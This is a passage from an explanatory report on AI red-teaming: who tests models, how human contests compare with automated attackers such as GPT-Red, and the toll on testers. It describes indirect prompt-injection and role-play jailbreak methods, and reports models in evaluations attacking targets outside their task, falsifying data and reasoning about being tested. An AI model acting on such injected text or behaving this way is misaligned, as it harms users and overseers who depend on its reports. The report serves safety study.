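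That is a modest sum for a company of Microsoft's size, and $25,000 would pay a full-time researcher for only part of a year. The lack of conditions is valuable, though, because it lets a laboratory study problems that no product team has asked about. It also means Microsoft can't rely on the laboratories to fill particular gaps in its own testing.

For the second part of EXTRA, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will join its red-teaming and contribute knowledge of a type of attack, a language, a culture or a technical field. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, said in the announcement that more capable models create new risks "particularly in low-resource settings", and that such partnerships draw attention to local dangers. A specialist from such a place might notice, for example, that a chatbot's advice depends on having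 a hospital nearby. Whether EXTRA improves Microsoft's products will depend on how often the company consults these specialists and what it does with their findings, neither of which it has yet described.

### Contractors and hired experts

Data companies supply developers with people as well as data. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested whether its Claude model could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. Two such companies, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, who worked in groups of eight to ten and had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

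Anthropic needed to know how much better people did with Claude than without it, so it needed a comparison group and outside graders. These participants didn't have to make Claude fail, or even judge its answers. One expert asking dangerous questions, as many of GPT-4's testers did, could not have measured how much the model helped.

Other contractors do work closer to content moderation. In *What AI safety evaluation looks like*, Outlier, a company that recruits people to help train AI, gives the example of a question about a chemical reaction. A thorough answer might help someone finish a research project, but a few more details could help someone cause harm. The evaluator has to decide whether the model gave the right amount of information under the developer's rules.

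Subject experts now also write tests. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out 52 laboratory procedures they had personally used, add realistic mistakes, and write three questions about each procedure. Another 12 experts answered the 156 questions to provide a human comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48%, compared with 36% for an expert at the 80th percentile. A good set of questions lets a developer test many later models without hiring the experts again. But it gradually becomes less useful, and OpenAI is already considering dropping this test because models have come close to the highest score they can realistically get.

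### Government institutes and independent evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, test unreleased models for national security risks and work on testing methods. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both institutes. Microsoft and CAISI planned to develop shared datasets and procedures for finding unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. CAISI may therefore help design methods that a company later uses on its own products.

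Both institutes depend on developers for early access. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Around the same time, the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

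Testers don't always get access to the version of a model that the public will use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified.

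METR, an American non-profit, began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which ran the TaskRabbit test on GPT-4. It measures how well models can work without human help, especially on AI research. For example, Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 were consistent with the company's own view that the model remained well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers.

Developers give these evaluators different amounts of time. The figures below come from miclchen, who compiled them with the help of a Claude model and spot-checked them. They cover only tests whose length is public.

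| Model and release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

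The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. None of the periods in the table is that long. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also received Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

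Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days to test a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Better tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against foreign governments.

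### Who tested GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach what OpenAI calls the Critical level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The system card describes tests by five outside groups in its sections on the model's behaviour and abilities.

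| Group | Time stated | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, a security company | None | Whether instructions hidden in outside material could make Astra take harmful actions |
| UK AI Security Institute | "Limited", with no figure | Whether Astra would attack systems outside its task or sabotage safety research, and whether it could control or shorten its written reasoning |
| Apollo Research | 3 days | Deception and sabotage |
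| SecureBio | None | Biological knowledge, laboratory-related tasks and refusals |
| Irregular, a security company | None | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and longer simulated attacks |

The groups tested different versions of the model. SecureBio tested two with safeguards and one from which OpenAI had removed the biological restrictions. Apollo had a nearly final version for three days, and on two of them it could use the model heavily and read its reasoning. Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards.

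Most of the groups compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was harder to hijack. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks collected in its "arenas", online contests in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Contest entrants had therefore helped test a model that most of them had probably never used. Astra was also more dangerous in the hands of someone it agreed to help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest set of tests, while Sol completed 34.

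The British institute gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond its task and attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, this fell to two in 500. Nothing real was at risk, and Astra often considered whether the situation was simulated, so the institute couldn't tell how it would behave on a real network. The institute also ran out of time for some tests of whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving during tasks.

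In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, OpenAI's Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time for testing.

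In 2022 OpenAI recruited individuals to test GPT-4 and let many of them explore. The outside groups in Astra's card are organisations with their own collections of tests, which they can run on one model after another. That makes a change like the one Irregular found easy to measure. But a difference like the one Roya Pakzad noticed, that GPT-4 made up more in Farsi than in English, is less likely to be found unless an organisation has already decided to test for it.

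OpenAI also consulted outsiders who did not test Astra themselves. Before the release, it brought 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists together for two days to discuss how someone might misuse a more capable model. It also surveyed 14 outside experts about which scores on some of its new biology tests should cause concern.

### Getting into the work

People come to red-teaming from many occupations, and no single qualification is standard. Security researchers have the most direct route into in-house teams and companies such as Irregular, because they already know how to attack systems. Other testers come from legal departments or from teams that enforce rules on online platforms. Red-teaming jobs pay a salary and give access to unreleased models, but employees may have to sign agreements that stop them from discussing what they find.

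Contract work through a data company requires less commitment from both sides. The contractor may need a doctorate for a biology project, but only good judgement and careful reading for one about everyday safety rules. Outlier's example of the chemistry question suggests that the hard part is deciding borderline cases consistently, which a good teacher or editor might do as well as a programmer.

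People with specialist knowledge can sometimes join red teams without having attacked a model before, as they could with OpenAI's 2023 network. Microsoft wants regional experts and practitioners as well as researchers for EXTRA. Its announcement doesn't include pay or conditions for these specialists, so someone considering the work would need to ask about both, and about permission to publish.

Students and academics can join a laboratory that studies AI safety. They can usually publish their results, but may have to work with public products instead of unreleased models. Prize contests are open to people with no employer or degree in the field, and a good result gives them something to show a recruiter.

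### What remains of the volunteers' methods

Like the early volunteers whom Inie and colleagues studied, today's testers aim to find a model's limits and try things without a theory. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, even professionals have little insight into why a successful prompt worked or which others would work. Handwritten jailbreaks also still circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings of characters that researchers generate with algorithms.

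Permission now matters more than a tester's good intentions. The volunteers decided for themselves whether an experiment was acceptable, while contractors and evaluators work under agreements that set out what to test. These agreements give companies more control over dangerous findings and testers some protection, but they also make it harder for testers to follow hunches outside the agreed scope.

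The biggest change is in what testers share. Professionals still share tools such as PyRIT but, unlike the volunteers, they usually keep their findings private until the problem is fixed. For instance, when Astra found unknown flaws in widely used software, OpenAI told the software's maintainers but didn't name the products publicly. This secrecy is sensible when a finding could help a criminal break into thousands of computers. It would be harder to justify for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since users could protect themselves if they knew.

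Machines now do much of the trial and error. OpenAI uses attacking models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks and adapt them to a model's replies. In another test, its security experts gave Astra the goal of breaking into a web browser and supervised it for safety, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they told Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours.

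## Who finds more failures: specialists, ordinary users or machines?

GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser without any ideas from the experts supervising it, which raises the question of what human testers still find that machines miss. A fair test would give specialists, ordinary users and programs the same model, amount of time and definition of a failure, but studies rarely do this. Most of the evidence comes from prize contests and from research on one kind of tester at a time. A few studies compare people with machines, but their headline figures are easy to misread.

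### A paid crowd in 2022

Anthropic's early crowdworker study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), describes in detail what a crowd finds. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people in the United States, nearly all recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant, typically for one to four exchanges, without knowing which model it was. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4.

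The assistant ran on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, most of them weights). Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model
- the same model with 14 sample conversations to imitate, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that wrote 16 replies to each message, from which a second program chose the two least harmful
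- a model that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback

The sample conversations made no clear difference. Choosing among 16 replies gave the best protection overall, although Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive. The models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by a program that scored the harm in their replies. At the largest size, they did as well as the models that chose among 16 replies. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

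These models are long out of date, but the findings about the crowd are still useful. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers also estimated how harmful a reply each worker could typically get, and found that some workers were much better than others. The researchers couldn't tell what the good ones had in common, because they had collected the data anonymously and could not match workers' backgrounds to their results.

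Pay explains some of the weak attacks. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, no matter how good their attacks were. Some reused one sentence asking for an insult, changing only the target group and the first letter of the insult. This was a sensible way to earn more per hour, but Anthropic learned little from these attacks.

The crowdworkers also missed some kinds of attack. Anthropic's own staff tested the models informally and got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. No crowdworker asked for malicious code, even though the models were trained partly on code. But the crowdworkers' instructions hadn't mentioned code, and the staff knew far more about the models. Nobody recorded how long the staff spent or how often they failed, so the study doesn't show that employees are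 better testers than crowdworkers.

### Can beginners do it?

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, ran a more controlled experiment. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 5 or less became the "novices", and the other 46 the "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their attacks. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, and could make as many attempts as they liked, each in a new conversation.

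The researchers graded the replies by hand. Experts more often got detailed stories and tended to succeed more times, while some novices never succeeded. Experience also helped people avoid asking directly for the fake story, which the model refused every time. Thirty-nine novices tried this at some point, compared with 11 experts.

But many people who knew little about jailbreaking succeeded, and the novices' ideas were more varied. Forty-one of the experts imitated jailbreaks that were already circulating, sometimes down to the names of the characters. Some novices came up with the same strategies on their own. Others pretended that the fake story would protect somebody from harm, which Yu and colleagues hadn't seen in existing jailbreaks. Every participant who tried this got a detailed story at least once.

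Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). With 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary users could get past the safeguards on GPT-3.5. It's weaker evidence about expertise, since participants rated themselves and those who gave up early may have been bored rather than unskilled. It also involved only one model and one request, for a fake news story. Anyone can tell whether a model has written one, but many of the failures that worry developers are much harder to recognise.

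### What subject and regional knowledge adds

Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, then rated how harmful the answers were. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether these workers understood enough chemistry to judge, and suggested asking organisations that specialise in such subjects to do this testing.

The case for specialists otherwise rests mainly on individual discoveries, such as Roya Pakzad's comparison of GPT-4's answers in English and Farsi. These examples show that specialist knowledge can help someone find a failure, but they don't measure how much a specialist adds. Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues gave the same task to people with and without specialist knowledge. To test this for medical advice, a developer could give doctors and patients the same chatbot for the same number of hours. Other doctors could then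 judge all the answers without knowing who had asked the questions. This would separate the skill of provoking a bad answer from the skill of recognising one, which most red-teaming mixes together. Doctors would almost certainly be better at recognising errors, but patients might be just as good at provoking them because they would describe their symptoms as patients normally do.

### What prize contests find

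Contests attract more testers than most companies could hire. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest held in 2023, people tried to make models disregard their instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several contests and studies in which skilled people outperformed the automated attacks of the time.

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger contest for attacks on AI agents, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers had written 44 scenarios, each with a rule for the agent to break. In one, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 and was supposed to refuse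 to buy a gun. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, and entrants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the British institute and its American counterpart.

Every model broke its rules in every scenario at least once. Entrants succeeded most often with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Their average success rate was 27.1% with this method and 5.7% when they attacked through the chat.

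A second Gray Swan contest, in late 2025, dealt only with hidden instructions and set a harder task. Attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful and then give an answer that didn't reveal it. For example, the agent might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

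As in Anthropic's study, a small group made most of the attempts. The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of them and a similar share of the successful attacks. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A contest may need hundreds of entrants mainly because nobody can predict which few will produce most of the successful attacks.

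Technical training doesn't seem to reliably predict who finds more failures. In a 2026 Fortune article, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Jeremy Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. When the platform opened in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots, and clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected ones within about a day.

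Gray Swan relaunched the platform in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. The 2025 contests offered $171,800 and $40,000.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The platform's online community has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested. He thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and the best entrants may be invited to do paid testing work. Fredrikson's company depends on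 good testers, which gives him a reason to encourage newcomers, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people are leaving.

A contest's prize rules affect what entrants look for. The spring 2025 contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and anyone who found a shorter one could take over the prize. This encouraged entrants to keep shortening an attack after it worked. But in all these contests, as at DEF CON, entrants had little reason to report a kind of harm that wasn't on the organisers' list.

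### How a machine searches for failures

Automated red-teaming usually runs as a loop. A generator, often a language model, proposes an input, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The generator then uses the score to improve its next proposal, either by reading a record of earlier attempts or through further training. One participant in the study by Yu and colleagues ran a version of this loop by hand, copying the target's replies into ChatGPT to get suggestions for a better attack.

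An early example is the Google DeepMind research mentioned above, in which one language model provoked offensive replies from a chatbot. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, also had the first model write questions aimed at other harms. They found groups of people whom the chatbot discussed offensively, private training data that it repeated, and harms that developed over a conversation. The chatbot also gave out the phone numbers of real people and hospitals as its own, an odd failure that few people would think to look for.

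A common problem with automated attack loops is that a generator rewarded only for success may find one attack that works and keep producing variations of it. In 2024, OpenAI tried to prevent this by having one model generate many different goals and training another to achieve them. The second model earned an extra reward when an attack differed from its earlier ones.

The other common problem is that the generator learns to fool the judge. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker was supposed to make a model output a particular phrase. It learned that repeating a piece of text many times raised its score, because language models tend to continue a repetition, but this revealed nothing useful about the defence. A person would have spotted this immediately, so the researchers recommend reading the attacks as well as watching the scores.

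GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses to attack its own models, is a much larger version of the loop. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained it together with the models it attacked. Most of the training concerned prompt injection. A typical round goes as follows:

1. A program chooses a task for the defending model, a harmful goal for GPT-Red, and one place where a real attacker might be able to insert text.
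2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, it earns nothing.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task.
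5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often kept using a narrow set of attacks. Against several defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one and adapt. The whole training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

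GPT-Red also worked outside its training. An AI agent ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office, talking to customers and setting prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### People and machines on the same targets

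In the newest direct comparison, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from the late 2025 contest and had an automated system, GPT-Red, attack GPT-5.1, one of the models that people had attacked. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the system succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% figure for people is probably lower than what the contestants achieved as a group. Dziemian and colleagues made a reference set from the contest with at most nine successful attacks per model in each scenario. It contains 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, which must have come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (109 ÷ 9 ≈ 12.1), or almost a third. Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average success rates, so the 13% may be an average over people's attacks rather than the share of scenarios that anyone solved.

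GPT-Red had also trained intensively for this kind of task, while the contestants had a few weeks and 13 models to choose from. Practice on the target made a large difference even without special training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people at everything, since people may find situations or types of attack that it misses.

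Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that human contestants did better than an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Most of the scenarios involved agents with some added defence. The search used an ordinary language model to improve its attacks and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one contestant succeeded in each of them.

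| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A model trained to attack | A search using a general-purpose model |
| Machine's success | 84% | 69% |
| People's success | 13%, probably an average | 100% for the whole group, 75% for the best individual |

Machines improved between the two studies, but it matters at least as much whether people are counted individually or as a group. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios in the earlier study, and the search outperformed all but the best of them. A group of several hundred is likelier to include somebody with the right idea, while the search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think it would have done much better with several runs.

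The right count depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether criminals could break into a product should treat the whole crowd as one attacker, because one success is enough. A manager deciding whom to employ needs to know what a typical or excellent tester finds for a given cost. Neither study measures this. A machine can make thousands of attempts while a person thinks about one, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of cost.

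Both comparisons also concern attacks whose success is easy to judge, such as getting an agent to send a file to a stranger. They are weak evidence about who is better at finding bad medical advice or subtle prejudice, where the hardest part may be noticing the failure.

### Speed, novelty and judgement

Machines have a clear advantage when a developer needs many attacks or has to repeat a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the number and variety of Microsoft's AI products made fully manual testing impractical. Machines can also produce enough attacks to train a model on, which human testers can't. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and afterwards GPT-Red's success rate against that model in the contest scenarios was below 4%.

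GPT-5.6 also resisted essentially all the attacks that people had written for the late 2025 contest. This is limited evidence of its robustness, because those people couldn't adapt their attacks to a model they had never seen. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had looked almost perfect against older or weaker attacks. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A new contest with GPT-5.6 as a target would better test whether people can still break it.

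The main argument for human testers is usually that they find new kinds of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes manual red-teaming as critical for this. A possible counterexample comes from OpenAI, which says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, in which the inserted text imitates the target's own written reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But Zou and colleagues had already described contestants using imitation reasoning in spring 2025, so the example doesn't show a machine finding a kind of attack before people did. GPT-Red's versions may be more elaborate, and finding the idea independently would still be an achievement.

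Judging harm is a more serious problem for machines, since the loop can only find failures that its judge can detect. A simple program can check whether an agent revealed a secret number. But for requests that a model should refuse, GPT-Red's training used written criteria to score how close each answer came to the most harmful one possible. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on these requests, and on images and long conversations, than on prompt injection.

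Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' attacks, then compared their ratings with the attackers' own. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement among the four ratings was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Training a program on such ratings can make its judgments of harm consistent, but not necessarily correct.

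People will therefore probably spend less time typing attacks and more time deciding what a machine should look for. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to general guidance about strategy, so a tester with a hunch could have it try thousands of variations. People also have to build a realistic copy of the system, limit the attacks to what a real attacker could do, and check the judge's decisions. Specialists and speakers of less common languages seem hardest to replace in checking those decisions, particularly where models have the same gaps in knowledge as the systems they test.

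Models may also take over some of the work of imagining new failures. OpenAI already had one inventing goals for attacks in 2024. Deciding which failures are unacceptable is different, because it depends on what a company and the people affected will tolerate as well as on skill at testing.

In the pharmacy example, an attacking model could have sent the chatbot 10,000 casually worded questions overnight and might well have found the problem with the cold and flu sachet before the customer did. But it would have needed a judge that accounted for the possibility that the sachet contained paracetamol. A judge that made the same mistake as the chatbot would have marked the dangerous answer as correct.

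## What does the work do to the people who do it?

Machines now write many of the attacks, but people still decide which replies are harmful, and often provoke them too. Testing a chatbot's arithmetic is probably no worse than other office work, but testers who look for racist abuse, encouragement to suicide or sexual material involving children may spend hours on things most people try to avoid. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes two people who had done such testing, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe that it takes "a deep emotional toll" and that they would remember one picture of a dead face for far too long.

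### Seeing harm and asking for it

Content moderators face much of the same material. Those who work for TikTok, YouTube and Meta have reported seeing beheadings and child sexual abuse, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). At OpenAI, a small team reads disturbing messages people have sent to ChatGPT. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a woman named Sarah recalls feeling as if she read people's diaries for a living.

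Red teamers have to imagine harmful material and ask for it convincingly, whereas moderators review what other people have made. One red teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." The testers they describe play a harasser, a terrorist or a sex trafficker, work out what that person would want from the model, and then judge how useful its answer would be.

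Pendse and colleagues think this active part can harm testers in ways that watching does not. Their main concern is moral injury, a psychologists' term for the guilt and shame people may feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. A tester who gets a model to write persuasive racist propaganda knows the work serves a good purpose, but may still be ashamed of having a talent for it.

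Another danger is that playing a role may affect testers after the session ends. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. Researchers have described moderators who gradually adopted the fringe opinions they were reading.

The evidence that taking part is worse than watching comes from people who did real harm. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. This comparison is weak because red teamers don't hurt anyone. A virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a better comparison. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when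 she communicated only by text.

That experiment makes it plausible that playing a villain to a chatbot is stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from red teamers, so their paper is better at explaining how the work could cause harm than at showing how often it does.

### What researchers have measured

Much of the evidence about professional red teamers comes from one small survey. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a summer 2023 survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviews with 22 such workers. Only nine of the survey respondents did any red-teaming, and four of those did only red-teaming.

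One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers talked, then discussed the language with colleagues. The researchers concluded that the better people were at getting a model to misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another interviewee preferred a ready-made list of prompts because they could then think, "okay, I didn't come up with this".

The survey's figures are less alarming than some of the interviews. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with harmful content slept worse. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with it, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. But the sleep and nightmare figures cover all 67 respondents, so they can't show how the nine red teamers were doing.

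Pendse and colleagues cite this study and press reports when they write that red teamers suffer from guilt, nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The survey doesn't support a claim that strong. When Zhang and colleagues later presented their conclusions to 14 content workers, moral injury was among the three problems participants were least inclined to recognise. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this isn't good evidence against moral injury among red teamers.

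The best measurements come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to those from universities in the capital. Participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice, and succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. They completed psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

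Participants' distress rose sharply, with an average increase slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes (Cohen's d = 1.08). They also became more conscious of stigma and believed others saw their group less favorably. Their personal self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly, though a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest fall.

Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One explained why the AI's insults were hard to dismiss: "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Failure could be painful too, and a participant whose attacks never worked was ashamed of having repeatedly drawn on personal experience to try to get ChatGPT to call people like him inferior.

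Yet 14 of the 20 Korean participants wanted more time. Several were proud of their successful attacks even when the replies hurt them, and some believed they were protecting other people from the same prejudice. According to Pendse and colleagues, Anthropic had also measured the well-being of its early crowdworkers, who generally felt positive about the task. Those crowdworkers could choose what to ask for, while the Korean participants had to provoke insults against people like themselves.

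Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a less carefully screened group might have fared worse. They also had no comparison group, such as participants who only read the chatbots' replies, so they couldn't test whether asking for abuse is more harmful than seeing it, which is the central claim about how red-teaming differs from moderation. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the researchers didn't repeat the questionnaires weeks or months later.

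These works are also less independent than they look, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research helped write *AURA*, *When Testing AI Tests Us* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues. Suh, the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and a researcher who led red-teaming at OpenAI were also among the organisers of a research workshop proposed in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024). The proposal treated the effects of the work, and how employers could protect people from them, as open questions. It also covered how companies recruit red teamers and what they owe them, because a permanent employee and a crowdworker may face quite different hazards.

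### Who gets the worst material?

The red teamers in China whom Ren and colleagues interviewed often had to cope alone. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said managers might give some guidance in meetings, but "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another felt he was adding to his colleagues' suffering. A company developing a therapy chatbot did arrange counselling, but for users who became distressed while helping to test it.

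Images and video were especially hard to bear. One interviewee compared labelling harmful material to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. The people assigned to red-teaming often had little power to object. In one case the whole team was four part-time interns.

A woman who worked for an e-commerce company described how its testing of AI-generated pornography passed from men to women. When she joined, most of the red team were men. The man who introduced her to the company, and who had resigned before she arrived, said looking at the material affected his sex life. A manager said the work could harm men's health. Men who were uncomfortable moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them all of this testing.

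She added that the atmosphere was more normal when a woman presented pornographic examples to the team than when a man did. The managers had evidently noticed that the work was unpleasant, but they responded by giving it to different people. This shows how a company can protect some of its staff at the expense of others. Ren and colleagues spoke to only two women, and the account of this change comes mainly from one of them, so it isn't evidence that the practice is common.

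Something similar can happen with race or religion. One red teamer in *AURA* didn't want "a team full of white guys" testing a product, but worried about the long-term effect on colleagues who repeatedly saw insults against their own group. Gillespie and colleagues warn that companies may rely unfairly on their minority employees. The Korean study suggests the worry is justified, since the participants' experience of prejudice helped them find failures and also made the failures hurt.

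### Pay and job security

Salaried red teamers usually have the most secure jobs, and some have an employee assistance programme, which typically offers counselling. Outside experts may earn a high hourly rate, but only for a short project. People who work through data companies often have low pay and little security.

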